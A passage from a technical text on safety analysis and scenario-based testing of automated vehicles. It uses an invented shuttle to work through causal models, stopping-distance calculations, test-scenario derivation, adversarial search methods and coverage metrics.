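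Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, demonstrate the difference with a camera-based detector and invented probabilities. Weather affects both how brightly objects are lit and how often the detector misses them. The figures for brightly lit objects are:

| Weather | Share of all objects | Share of brightly lit objects | Miss rate when brightly lit |
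|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 60% | 82.5% | 4% |
| Rain | 30% | 15% | 8% |
| Snow | 10% | 2.5% | 10.5% |

Across all objects, the detector misses 5.5%. Among brightly lit objects it misses only 4.8%, so brightness seems to help. But most brightly lit objects are in sunshine, when detection is easier anyway. To find the effect of brightness itself, the engineers have to keep the weather as it is and make everything bright. They do this by weighting the miss rates by the shares of all objects:

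0.6 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.1 × 10.5% = 5.85%

So brightness makes detection slightly worse. When Gansch and colleagues add software that favours bright images, as the correlation suggests, the overall miss rate rises to 5.66%. If the software favours medium brightness instead, as the causal calculation suggests, the rate falls below its original level to 5.39%, a reduction of only about one miss in fifty. Still, a team that relied on the correlation would have made the vehicle worse at detection while believing that the data supported the change.

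The paper also compares causal networks with fault trees, diagrams in which engineers trace a failure down to basic events that they assume to be independent. Its second example has two sensors that back each other up. Dense traffic hides objects from the first sensor and also impairs the second, so both can fail for the same reason. The whole system is 32 times as likely to miss a mostly hidden object in dense traffic as one in clear view in light traffic. Removing whatever hides the objects would cut the miss rate by a factor of 1.97. An estimate based on correlation is 2.49, which is too high because objects in plain view also tend to be large and in light traffic.

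These figures do not come from a real perception system either, and Gansch and colleagues leave validation with real data to future work. The example is still relevant to whether the shuttle needs a second kind of sensor. If heavy rain impairs both sensors, the second one helps less than a calculation that assumes independent failures would suggest.

### Structural causal models and the effect of rain

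A structural causal model has equations in place of the tables. Formally, it consists of:

- background variables U₁, …, Uₙ, whose causes lie outside the model, with a probability distribution over their values;
- modelled variables X₁, …, Xₙ;
- a function fᵢ for each modelled variable, so that Xᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ are the values of its direct causes in the model and uᵢ is the value of its background variable.

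If no variable causes itself, directly or through others, the values of the background variables determine the values of all the other variables. Koopmann and colleagues also require the background variables to be independent of one another. This condition fails when the model omits a cause that two variables share.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y in the altered model, whereas P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X happened to equal x.

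Suppose that the operator of the invented shuttle wants to raise its speed limit from 20 km/h to 8 metres per second (29 km/h), so that it keeps up with other traffic. As evidence, the engineers have recordings of human drivers on the same street, who travel at 8 m/s in the dry and slow down to 5 m/s in heavy rain. The stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2μg)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, μ the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and g gravity, 9.81 m/s². The first term is the distance the vehicle covers during the delay, and the second is the distance it covers while braking as hard as the tyres allow, which is harder than a standing passenger can bear. Rain makes the road slippery and blurs the view, so it lowers μ and lengthens t. To keep the example simple, the shuttle and the human drivers have the same delays.

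| Situation | v (m/s) | t (s) | μ | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, as recorded | 8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 8.7 m |
| Heavy rain, as recorded | 5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 8.2 m |
| Heavy rain, speed kept at 8 m/s | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 16.2 m |

Heavy rain nearly doubles the shuttle's stopping distance if it keeps driving at 8 m/s. But the recorded drivers could stop in a slightly shorter distance in heavy rain than in the dry, so an engineer who looked only at the correlation could conclude that rain is harmless. If a pedestrian stepped out 12 metres ahead of the shuttle in heavy rain, a shuttle driving at 8 m/s would hit her at about 21 km/h. At the current limit of 20 km/h, it needs about 9.5 metres and stops in time.

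To reveal the danger, the engineers have to intervene on speed as well as rain. In a model of human drivers, one equation makes speed depend on rain, so do(rain = heavy) alone still gives a speed of 5 m/s and a stopping distance of 8.2 metres. Replacing that equation with the shuttle's fixed speed gives do(rain = heavy, v = 8), which matches the operator's plan to run the shuttle on the same street.

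More recordings might not help. If nobody drives at 8 m/s in heavy rain, the data contain no such case, and the matching row of a Bayesian network's table stays empty. With an equation, the engineers can calculate the missing case because the same physics of braking applies at 8 m/s as at the recorded speeds. Zou points out that a predictive model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but assurance requires knowing how safety changes when visibility itself gets worse. On the shuttle's street, poor visibility is correlated with fewer collisions, although worsening visibility makes a collision more likely.

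Engineers can also use an equation to answer counterfactual questions about a single past event. After a near miss in the rain, for example, they can keep that day's background values, change the speed from 8 to 5 m/s and work out whether the shuttle would have stopped in time. The probability tables of a Bayesian network are generally not enough to answer such questions.

In ISO 21448's terms, heavy rain is a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns a weakness of the system into hazardous behaviour. As *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* (Neurohr, 2023) summarises the standard, the weakness is present from the design stage and the triggering condition activates it during operation. The faster shuttle's weakness would be that it does not slow down in rain. This weakness would also be present on dry days, but a test in dry conditions could not detect it.

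### From causal models to safety requirements

By 2022, engineers had proposed writing the operational design domain (ODD) as a structural causal model. Experts would specify the variables and causal links, partly from existing hazard analyses, and engineers would estimate the probabilities from data. They would then calculate how strongly each combination of conditions causes an outcome such as a missed obstacle, and use the worst combinations as candidates for tests.

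Koopmann and colleagues examine one danger in more detail, friction of 0.4 or less between road and tyres. They draw a diagram of its causes, including weather, temperature and tyres, and its effects on how hard the vehicle must brake and steer. If the effect is strong enough, they look for a cause that the developers can control and derive a rule from it. Their example is that the vehicle should not operate when precipitation is at least 10 mm an hour and the temperature is 0 °C or lower. They contrast this with a general rule to stay five metres from other road users, which also reduces the average danger but does not help a car that skids on an empty icy road. Developers also could not cite the general rule in a safety case as evidence that the vehicle copes with ice.

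Zou and colleagues extend the approach in their Structural Causal World Models (SCWMs). An SCWM covers conditions in the environment, the context of use and the system itself. It combines causal dependencies, probabilities and symbolic constraints (rules that a program can check). Zou and colleagues intend it for any safety-critical field, and apply it to hazard analysis, passing requirements from the system down to its parts, and adjusting safety constraints to the context.

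A small SCWM for the invented shuttle could contain the braking equation, the frequency of rain, the range of friction on the wet street, and the wear on the shuttle's tyres. Its constraint could be that the stopping distance never exceeds 12 metres. The engineers would then proceed as follows:

1. They look for conditions that break the constraint and find heavy rain at 8 m/s.
2. They trace the equation back to its inputs. In heavy rain, braking from 8 m/s takes 8.2 metres, which leaves 3.8 metres for the delay.
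3. They turn this into a requirement on a component. The shuttle would have to detect the pedestrian and start braking within 0.48 seconds, slightly faster in heavy rain than it now does in the dry.
4. If the detector cannot do that, they adjust the speed to the weather. With a delay of one second, the highest safe speed in heavy rain is about 6.5 m/s.
5. They check how sensitive the result is. If wet leaves lower μ to 0.3, the shuttle needs 13.7 metres even at 6.5 m/s, so the new limit is too high for autumn.

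Anyone who questions the 6.5 m/s limit can trace it back to the hazard. An attribute list with the entry "heavy rain: at most 6.5 m/s" would give the limit without the reason, so nobody would know that it has to change when the leaves fall.

Zou and colleagues illustrate the method by analysing hazards and deriving safety requirements for examples from automated driving. Such examples can show that engineers are able to write and use the model, but not that it reveals hazards a conventional analysis would miss. To test that, two teams could analyse the same vehicle with different methods and compare their findings with what later went wrong on the road. The paper also presents SCWMs as a basis for checking probabilistic guarantees and for monitoring a system in operation, but the examples are not enough to support these more ambitious uses.

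The same caution applies to the aim of closing the semantic gap. If the designers intend the shuttle to be careful in poor visibility, building a causal model forces them to choose a variable for visibility and a limit for it, which closes the gap for that intention. The model does not help with intentions that it has no variables for, such as not frightening people at the bus shelter.

### Checking the model

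Experts reviewing a causal model should pay particular attention to missing arrows. Koopmann and colleagues explain that a missing arrow rules out a direct influence, whereas an arrow only means that one is possible. The shuttle's model has no arrow from rain to pedestrians. A reviewer might object that people in a downpour lower their heads, put up umbrellas and hurry across the street. The engineers would then have to add variables to the model for how suddenly pedestrians appear and how well the cameras can see them. Gansch and colleagues prefer to get the arrows from experts but the probabilities from data, because human estimates of probabilities are prone to bias.

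Field data can refute a model even when the experts agree on it. If rain affects stopping distance only through speed, delay and friction, then trips that match on all three should have the same stopping distance whether it rained or not. If the distances differ, the model lacks a variable or an arrow. Engineers can also use the graph to decide what to record. To study the effect of low friction, Koopmann and colleagues derive nine variables to measure, including speed, tyre pressure and tyre temperature, and explain how to obtain each from the vehicle.

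However, a model can match the data and still get the causes wrong. Koopmann and colleagues construct two models of heavy rain with different causes, one representing reality and the other an expert's attempt to describe it. Both give the same frequency of heavy rain, so comparing frequencies shows no difference between them, but a comparison that includes the dependencies between variables does show one. Even two models that agree on every observed probability can predict different results for an intervention.

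Adee's doctoral thesis applied a similar approach to a real perception system that detects vehicles by lidar. It comb
ines a Bayesian network with statistical hypothesis tests to model and discover the system's triggering conditions. This is stronger evidence that the approach is practical than the invented figures of Gansch and colleagues, although the thesis covers one sensing task rather than a whole street.

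Engineers can also check the environment model against a hazard analysis. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they draw the system as a set of control loops and consider how each command could be dangerous if it came at the wrong time or not at all. For the shuttle, a missing brake command could result from a dirty lens, a late detection or an operator who overrode the system. If the environment model has no variable for one of these causes, it has a gap.

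*AV-SLAF* combines STPA with cause trees and layered descriptions of the ODD. A case study of autonomous port vehicles produced 84 pairs, each a performance limitation and a condition that triggers it. *Structural causal modeling and STPA* (Riccardi, Compare and colleagues, 2025) proposes integrating STPA with structural causal models for a hydrogen-powered rail system. The combination suits new technologies, which have little accident data, because STPA can supply variables for the model before anything has gone wrong. But if the same team does the hazard analysis and builds the model, it may overlook the same thing in both.

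### Why engineers cannot prove that the model is complete

To prove the model complete, engineers would need a list of everything on the street that can affect safety, and that list would itself be the complete model. The checks above can only reveal omissions that show up in the data or occur to a reviewer. Adee calls complete ignorance of a factor ontological uncertainty, distinguishes it from ordinary uncertainty, and holds that engineers can never entirely disregard it for highly automated vehicles in an open environment.

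Better probabilities do not solve this problem. Suppose that the shuttle's model has exactly the right frequencies for rain, vans and people on foot, but does not include electric scooters. The model then assigns no probability to a rider who comes out between two vans at 5 m/s, so the engineers have no figure to correct. Ma and colleagues argue that better calibration of a runtime world model likewise cannot recover a hazard that the model does not represent. The safety case should therefore include the completeness of the environment model as an assumption, along with an estimate of what the model omits.

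Adding everything anyone can think of makes the model unmanageable. If the detector's delay depends on five conditions with four values each, its probability table has 4⁵ = 1,024 rows. A sixth condition with four values raises this to 4,096, and most rows will describe situations that nobody has recorded. An equation needs far fewer numbers, but the engineers have to know its form. They know it for braking, but not for how a neural network responds to rain, dusk and a dark coat together.

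People also make the model larger. Twenty pedestrians form 190 pairs who may influence one another, and the number of pedestrians changes as they come and go. When a pedestrian steps forward, the shuttle slows, which leads her to step further forward. This forms a loop, which the definition above does not allow. The usual remedy is to copy every variable for each moment, so a five-second encounter with ten moments per second needs 50 copies of each. Koopmann and colleagues avoid the problem in their friction model by assuming that no other vehicle influences what the automated vehicle does. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Embodied Systems* (2024) proposes dividing models into self-contained modules and representing time in a constant amount of space. It also proves that such models can handle sets whose members change.

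Every simplifying assumption makes the model smaller but reduces the number of situations it applies to. A model without other vehicles may be good enough for calculating the shuttle's braking distance, but it can't be used to predict whether a sudden stop will cause the van behind to hit the shuttle.

### The objection that causal structure is itself an assumption

Critics can object that engineers choose the arrows in a causal graph rather than deriving them from the data, because the same correlations often fit several graphs. If the engineers choose the wrong graph, they get a precise but wrong prediction of what an intervention would do on the street, and the mathematics makes that prediction look better supported than it is.

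The usual reply is that engineers cannot avoid such assumptions. Anyone who uses records of human drivers to predict how a driverless shuttle will perform assumes that the relationships in those records will still hold when software is driving. A graph shows this assumption as arrows that a reviewer can dispute, while a correlational analysis leaves it unstated. That is a good reason to draw the graph, but the arrows may still be wrong.

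Engineers' confidence in an arrow should depend on how they could test it. The arrow from friction to stopping distance rests on physics, and they can confirm it on a wet test track. They can also test the arrow from brightness to the detector's output by changing the brightness of stored images and rerunning the detector. Experiments with people in traffic are much harder. Koopmann and colleagues consider them ethical only if researchers can expect them not to increase the danger, and nobody could justify making black ice on a public road. Results from a test track or a simulator apply to the street only if an intervention has the same effects in both places, and showing this requires further evidence.

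The arrow from rain to pedestrian behaviour therefore has the weakest support in the shuttle's model. The engineers can film the street in all weathers, but they cannot make it rain while holding everything else constant. People may also learn that the shuttle always stops for them, and start stepping out in front of it in the rain when they would have waited for a human driver. Recordings made before the service began cannot show this effect.

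## Deriving test scenarios from the model

According to the stopping-distance formula, the invented shuttle cannot stop for a pedestrian who steps out 12 metres ahead if it is driving at 8 m/s in heavy rain. The engineers assumed values for the friction of the wet road and the delay before the brakes act, so the real shuttle may do better or worse, and they need a test to find out. They also need to decide which claim the test is about before they run it, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick one that fits the result.

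### From a hazard to a concrete test

Engineers can derive the test from the environment model in six steps:

1. Choose a hazard. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle and the shuttle hits them.
2. Trace its causes in the environment model. Whether the shuttle stops in time depends on its speed, the distance to the pedestrian, the friction and the delay. Rain affects the last two.
3. Name the triggering conditions. Heavy rain is one, because the shuttle has the weakness of driving at the same speed in all weather. A dark coat against a dark van may be another, and needs scenarios of its own.
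4. Set a range for each parameter. The pedestrian appears 1 to 30 metres ahead and moves at 0.5 to 2.5 m/s, rain falls at 0 to 20 mm an hour, and friction is between 0.4 and 0.7.
5. Fix concrete values. An adult steps out 12 metres ahead at 1.5 m/s, rain falls at 12 mm an hour, friction is 0.4 and the shuttle is driving at 8 m/s.
6. Record which claim the scenario tests. Here it is the claim that the shuttle stops before it reaches a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. That claim supports the limit of one such collision per 15.4 million km, a quarter of what the top claim allows.

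The delay has no range in step 4 because it is part of the shuttle's own behaviour. Testers set the rain and measure the delay. If they set the delay as well, they would be checking the formula again instead of the shuttle.

The wording of the claim in step 6 determines what counts as a failure. At 8 m/s in heavy rain, the shuttle reaches the pedestrian's line of travel about 1.6 seconds after she appears. If the shuttle is two metres wide and passes one metre from the van, someone running at 2.5 m/s has already crossed its path by then. There is no collision, although the shuttle is still travelling at 21 km/h. The engineers should therefore fail any run in which the shuttle does not stop before that line, even if it hits nobody.

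### Four levels of scenario

Engineers often distinguish further levels of detail between a sentence about a pedestrian and a full set of values. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels, which go back to a research project called PEGASUS.

| Level | Form | For the invented shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | a description in ordinary language | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle in the rain. |
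| Abstract | a formal statement of what has to happen | At the start, a van hides the pedestrian from the cameras. At the end, she is in the shuttle's path. The road is wet throughout. |
| Logical | parameters with ranges | distance 1 to 30 m, pedestrian's speed 0.5 to 2.5 m/s, friction 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Concrete | one value for every parameter | distance 12 m, pedestrian's speed 1.5 m/s, friction 0.4 |

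Claims usually concern the functional or abstract scenario, but every test runs a concrete one. The engineers' choices in deriving concrete scenarios can exclude part of the hazard. If they start the range for the distance at 10 metres, no run will show what happens at nine. It is therefore worth keeping all four versions of the scenario in the safety case, with the reason for each range, so that an assessor can see where a situation was excluded.

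### What makes a scenario meaningful

A simulator can run millions of combinations of values, and most of them tell the engineers nothing about their claim. A scenario is worth running if it meets five conditions:

- It is physically possible. Heavy rain on a road with a friction of 0.7 can occur only in the first moments of a downpour, but testers who draw rain and friction independently will get this combination often. The environment model prevents this, because it has an arrow from rain to friction.
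- It lies in the ODD or at its edge. The shuttle does not operate in a snowstorm, so a test in one has no bearing on the top claim. A test with the first few snowflakes does, because the shuttle has to end its trip safely.
- It is tied to a claim. If the shuttle brakes sharply on an empty street, this matters for the claim about passengers who fall, and not for the one about pedestrians.
- Its result could change a decision. The shuttle will almost certainly stop for a pedestrian 60 metres ahead and will almost certainly not stop for one a metre ahead. The engineers learn more from distances close to the predicted stopping distance.
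- The engineers can estimate its exposure. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a failure is compatible with the top claim.

The last two conditions work together. Once every 500 km, the shuttle meets a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Suppose it drives in heavy rain 1% of the time, people step out just as often in the rain, and half of them appear too close for it to stop from 8 m/s. It will then fail to stop in time once every 100,000 km. Even if only one failure in ten leads to a collision, the collision rate is 15 times the permitted rate, and it would still be too high if heavy rain were ten times rarer. The tests should therefore include heavy rain, even though the shuttle seldom drives in it.

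A scenario can also test several claims that conflict. On a dry road, the shuttle brakes for the pedestrian at 6.9 metres per second squared, so the same run can support the claim about pedestrians and refute the one about passengers. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) handles such conflicts by ranking objectives. It formalises 19, from avoiding pedestrians to keeping to the middle of the lane, and gives each a weight of 2*ᵐ*, where *m* is the number of objectives with lower priority. In its example with four objectives, a collision has a weight of 8 and driving too close to something on the right has a weight of 1, so a run with both scores 9. The other three weights add up to 6, so no combination of them can outweigh a collision.

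A combined score is useful for comparing two versions of a vehicle. In a safety case, the engineers should also keep the separate results, because each belongs to a different claim. The scores also depend on how severity is defined. Chang and colleagues can measure how badly a vehicle breaks a clearance rule by its worst moment or by the sum of all its breaches, and the choice can change which of two runs scores better.

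### Scenario languages

Engineers can write a logical scenario as a program. *Scenic* (2020) introduces a programming language in which they place objects in a scene, describe how the objects behave, and assign probability distributions to the values left open. They can add hard constraints, which every scene must meet, and soft constraints, which must hold with a stated probability. Each run of the program generates one concrete scenario. A program of about 20 lines can describe bumper-to-bumper traffic.

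Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used Scenic to test a real car that turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 seconds into the run), how far she walks before hesitating, and how long she hesitates. The tool VerifAI drew these values, simulated each case and calculated how close the car came to violating a formal safety property. The team then repeated selected cases on a test track with a dummy. On the track, 62.5% of the cases that had been unsafe in simulation were unsafe again, compared with 6.7% of those that had been safe.

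Because Fremont and colleagues wrote the safety property alongside the scenario, they could trace every failure to a requirement. But Scenic does not check whether anyone could have avoided a collision, which depends on the ranges its users choose. The shuttle's engineers could add a hard constraint that the pedestrian never appears closer than a careful driver's stopping distance.

In a Scenic program, engineers have to specify how each road user behaves. In a declarative specification, they state only what must happen, and a solver works out how. Bartocci and colleagues give the example of an overtaking car that starts 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane, moves to the left, and ends up 5 to 10 metres in front. Their program, RoadLogic, turns such a specification into logical rules. A solver then looks for a plan that satisfies the rules on a road divided into cells one metre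 long and one lane wide. A motion planner converts the plan into realistic trajectories, and a monitor rejects any run that breaks the original specification.

Bartocci and colleagues tried RoadLogic on seven specifications. When they generated ten runs of each, all 70 met their specification, but the runs were very similar because the solver typically made a new plan by changing the last step of the previous one. When the team drew the starting values at random and generated 50 runs of each, the runs varied much more, but some broke their specification and others took too long to compute.

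The monitor gives good evidence that a run shows the situation the engineers asked for, but they still have to connect that situation to a safety claim. RoadLogic is also a poor tool for finding failures, because its planning rules forbid collisions. The seven specifications contain only vehicles, so the shuttle's engineers would first have to add pedestrians.

### Searching for failures

Engineers can look for failures more directly by starting with a hazard analysis. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) describe hazardous situations in ordinary language and have a language model write the simulation code. In one of their six scenarios, which closely resembles the shuttle's, a child runs into the road between parked vehicles. They report that 1,024 runs with the simulator's own driving software produced 127 collisions, 89 of them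 with pedestrians or cyclists.

In principle, this method keeps scenarios closely linked to the claim because each one comes from a hazard. However, only 91.5% of the 200 evaluated programs matched their descriptions. About one in twelve would therefore produce evidence about something other than its hazard, and an assessor who read only the description would not notice. The results also need caution because the summary lists one collision in which the car never came closer than 30 metres to the obstacle.

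The method does not separate avoidable from unavoidable collisions either. Its ranges include a car driving at 50 km/h when a pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead. With the dry-road friction from the shuttle example, the car would need 14 metres to stop even if it reacted instantly.

Crash records are another source of test scenarios. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, took 143 crashes between two cars in China and chose the most common type, a rear-end collision. Zhou varied four parameters: the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them and how hard the front car brakes. Dividing each parameter's range into steps gave 60,480 concrete scenarios. Zhou then ran 11,000 tests of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, with a search algorithm that spends more time near dangerous cases. The car crashed in 23.02% of the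 tests, compared with 4.37% when Zhou drew the values at random.

The search found five times as many crashes for the same effort, but only within a narrow scenario. Zhou fixed the conditions as clear weather, a dry road and an unobstructed view because these were the most common. But the road was wet, flooded or icy in 45 of the 143 crash records, and something blocked the view in 32. If the shuttle's engineers did the same, they would exclude both the rain and the parked van from all their tests.

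Zhou also does not check which crashes were avoidable. At one extreme of the ranges, Apollo drives at 16.5 m/s only 13.5 metres behind a car that is travelling at 5.5 m/s and slowing down. If Apollo took half a second to react, it would have to brake at about 11 metres per second squared, which is over 1 g and more than ordinary tyres can manage. Such a crash shows little about the quality of the software unless Apollo itself created the dangerous gap.

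*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARS, a method that picks the nearby vehicle most likely to come into conflict with the car under test and uses machine learning to steer it towards a collision. CARS then replays the encounter with the same attacking vehicle, but with a model of a careful and competent driver controlling the car under test. It attributes the collision to the car under test only if the model driver avoids it.

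With the main driver model, which follows a UN regulation on automated lane keeping, 88.7% of the collisions generated by CARS were attributable. For three other generators, the figure was between 7.3% and 44.8%. At 7.3%, more than nine in ten crashes do not show whether the tested car drove worse than a careful human. The choice of driver model affects the result. Two alternatives gave 79.7% and 97.1% for CARS, but only 2.2% of the collisions were unavoidable under all three. On roundabouts, the CARS figure with the main model fell to 57.5%. Xiao and colleagues explain that the model driver can only brake, which helps less when vehicles approach from the side.

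CARS covers only vehicles, but the shuttle's engineers could borrow the idea of a model driver. They would have to decide when that driver takes over. If it takes over when the pedestrian appears, it is travelling at 8 m/s in heavy rain with the same delay as the shuttle, so it also needs 16.2 metres to stop and the collision looks unavoidable. If it drives the whole route, it slows to 5 m/s when the rain gets heavy, as the drivers in the recordings did, and stops in 8.2 metres. Only the second comparison shows that the shuttle was going too fast before the pedestrian stepped out.

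Unavoidable collisions still count towards the top claim, which sets a limit on all collisions with people and vehicles, but they are not evidence of a fault in the detector or the planning software.

### Scenarios drafted by language models

Language models can write both code and test scenarios. Chang and colleagues use one to help reconstruct near-accidents from collision reports. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) give a language model running on a laptop a description of the operating conditions, the system and its requirements, and ask it for difficult cases. They use a second model to critique each draft before it goes to a simulator.

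The system under test is a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles around the edge of a circular room without hitting obstacles. It tries each layout 50 times. If the robot completes the task 45 times or fewer, collides more than 24 times or visits too few tiles, the program prompts the language model for similar layouts. Otherwise, it prompts for different ones. Hodge and colleagues compared 512 layouts from the language model with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot collided more often and completed fewer tasks in the language model's layouts.

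Those layouts also covered a narrower range of conditions. Most had 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum for each, and some had more than 10 obstacles although the instructions forbade it. A failure in a layout with too many obstacles falls outside the stated conditions, so it does not count against a claim about them. Revising a draft can also change what it tests. One revised layout has fewer obstacles around the starting point, to reduce crashes. The robot collided 89 times in 50 attempts instead of 144, but it ran out of time in 15 attempts instead of two. Hodge and colleagues recommend using the method alongside random generation, which is sensible because the method's coverage is so narrow.

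Hodge and colleagues make an unusually explicit link between failed tests and a safety claim. They group the failed layouts by the language model's descriptions of them, such as "dense cluster of obstacles near the agent's starting point". They treat each group as a triggering condition, name the weakness it exposes, and connect both to a claim in a GSN diagram. But one of their triggering conditions is a gap narrower than the robot. If that gap is the only way to a tile, the layout causes the failure, because no navigation software could get the robot there.

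Someone therefore has to review the drafts. In *AutonomyLens*, a design for testing drones, Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) treat everything a language model writes as a proposal until a developer accepts it. They also want each explanation of a failure to point to specific moments and signals in the recording, because a language model can produce a convincing story about a failure that had several causes. The design is at an early stage, and they report no test results.

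| Method | Link to the claim | Failures nobody could have avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Scenic programs | kept if the engineers write the safety property with the scenario | possible unless a constraint excludes them |
| RoadLogic | reliable up to the specified situation; the engineers add the claim | does not search for failures |
| Hazard analysis (Chandra Shekar and Arab) | kept in the description, but lost in about one program in twelve | included without a check |
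| Crash records (Zhou) | weak, since the scenario comes from a common type of crash | included without a check |
| Adversarial learning (CARS) | direct for claims about matching a careful driver | 11.3% by the main driver model, 2.2% by all three |
| Language-model drafts (Hodge and colleagues) | explicit, but based on the language model's descriptions | probably included |

For the shuttle, a Scenic program with the environment model's ranges would be a good basis, because the engineers already know the hazard and the claim. They could also search those ranges for the worst values, use a model driver to sort the failures, and have a language model draft situations they had overlooked.

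### From the test result back to the claim

In the invented tests, the shuttle behaves as the formula predicted. At 8 m/s, it stops for the pedestrian in dry weather and hits her in heavy rain. The engineers now have to go back up the trace to find the highest entry that needs to change.

The detector is too slow for the shuttle to drive at 8 m/s in heavy rain, so the shuttle needs a lower speed limit in those conditions. At 6.5 m/s, the speed from the causal model, it would just manage to stop for a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, but 12 metres is only one value the engineers chose from a range. In dry conditions, the shuttle can stop for pedestrians who appear nine metres ahead or further. To do the same in heavy rain, it must drive no faster than about 5.3 m/s, so the designers set the limit at 5 m/s. At that speed, its stopping distance is 8.2 metres.

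The new rule requires new test scenarios. When heavy rain stops, the cameras have a clear view again, but the road is still slippery. If the shuttle returned to 8 m/s immediately, it would need 12.2 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian 12 metres ahead. The limit therefore has to stay in force until the road has dried. The shuttle also needs a way to recognise heavy rain, and if its rain sensor fails, it will drive at 8 m/s in heavy rain.

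| Entry in the trace | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit in the top claim | 29 km/h | 29 km/h; 18 km/h in heavy rain and until the road has dried |
| Claim about the hazard | The shuttle stops before it reaches a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. | The shuttle stops before it reaches a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle 9 to 30 metres ahead. |
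| Triggering condition | heavy rain | heavy rain or a wet road that the shuttle does not recognise |
| Logical scenario | distance 1 to 30 m | distance 9 to 30 m |
| Concrete scenario | 12 m, heavy rain, 8 m/s | 12 m, heavy rain, 5 m/s |
| Result | reaches the pedestrian's line at 21 km/h | stops 3.8 m before the line |

An assessor can follow this table down from the top claim to the test, or start with the 5 m/s limit and find the hazard it addresses. If the operator asks to raise the limit, the table shows which scenario the engineers have to repeat.

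The run at 12 metres tested the easy part of the new range. At nine metres, the shuttle has only 0.3 metres to spare in the dry and 0.8 metres in heavy rain. If its delay in the dry were 0.55 seconds instead of 0.5, it would fail. If wet leaves reduced the friction to 0.3, it would need 9.2 metres to stop even at 5 m/s. The claim therefore depends on the assumption that friction stays above about 0.32. In autumn, the operator has to clear the leaves or lower the speed limit a little further.

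The upper end of the range matters less. Even at 8 m/s, a pedestrian more than 30 metres ahead is in view for nearly four seconds before the shuttle reaches her. If she walks at a normal pace, she has crossed its path by then. If she stops in the road, the van no longer hides her, so the engineers can cover that case with an ordinary scenario of a person standing in the road.

Pedestrians who appear closer than nine metres need a separate argument. Restricting the claim made it true but did nothing to protect these people. If one in ten of the pedestrians who step out is that close, the shuttle meets one every 5,000 km, while the limit for the whole hazard is one collision per 15.4 million km. The engineers could have the shuttle drive further from the parked vehicles. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s takes two-thirds of a second to cross each additional metre, and a shuttle at 8 m/s covers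 5.3 metres in that time. Where the street is too narrow, they could lower the speed beside parked vehicles in all weather, or ask the council to remove some of the parking bays. Arguing that the shuttle brakes hard and hits people only at low speed would not be enough, because the top claim covers every collision.

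## Deciding whether the scenarios are enough

The engineers of the invented shuttle have derived scenarios for one hazard, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. They will do the same for cyclists, cars that pull out of parking bays and passengers who fall, and at some point they have to stop. To justify stopping, they can measure coverage, the fraction of the modelled range of situations included in the tests. This fraction means little until the engineers specify the denominator, which can be the attributes of the ODD, the combinations of their values, recorded traffic, or a list of triggering conditions.

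### Attributes and combinations

Suppose the engineers describe each encounter by ten factors, such as rain, light, the pedestrian's coat and the colour of the parked van, and allow four values for each. Four scenarios can include all 40 values, because each scenario contains one value of every factor. Those four scenarios would include rain, but they may not include rain together with a dark coat.

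A stricter measure comes from de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*. They sort scenarios into categories, label them with tags taken from the ODD, and count how many scenarios in each category have each tag. Every count is capped at a chosen number *n*, and coverage is the sum of the capped counts divided by the highest sum possible:

coverage = Σ min(*n*, count) / (*n* × number of tags × number of categories)

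For the shuttle, let *n* be 10, with the tags "rain" and "low sun" and the categories "pedestrian steps out" and "car pulls out". If the four combinations of tag and category have counts of 40, 12, 10 and 3, the capped counts add up to 33 out of 40, and coverage is 82.5%. The cap prevents the 40 scenarios with a pedestrian in rain from making up for having only three with a car in low sun.

To test every combination of the ten factors, the engineers would need 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 scenarios, which would take a computer about two years to run at one minute each. Combinatorial testing reduces the number by requiring only that every pair of values from two different factors occurs together in at least one scenario. Any two factors have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, and a scenario can contain only one of them, so the set needs at least 16 scenarios. With ten factors the minimum is somewhat higher, but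 still far below a million.

A set of scenarios that covers every pair of values can still miss a failure that occurs only when three values combine. If the detector misses people only when they wear dark coats and stand in front of dark vans in heavy rain, the set may include each pair of these conditions but never all three together. Three factors with four values each have 64 combinations, so 16 scenarios leave out at least 48.

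Another weakness of pairwise testing is that a single run of each pair can miss faults in a neural network. In conventional software, if a fault depends on only two values, one run with that pair will reveal it. But if the detector misses 5% of people under a certain pair of conditions, a single run will pass 95 times out of 100. Wiesbrock goes further and considers combinatorial test results for AI systems invalid unless the testers also know how often each combination occurs in the target environment. They do need those frequencies to estimate a failure rate, but the requirement is too strict if they only want to find failures, since a failed run is informative however rare its conditions are.

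### Recorded traffic

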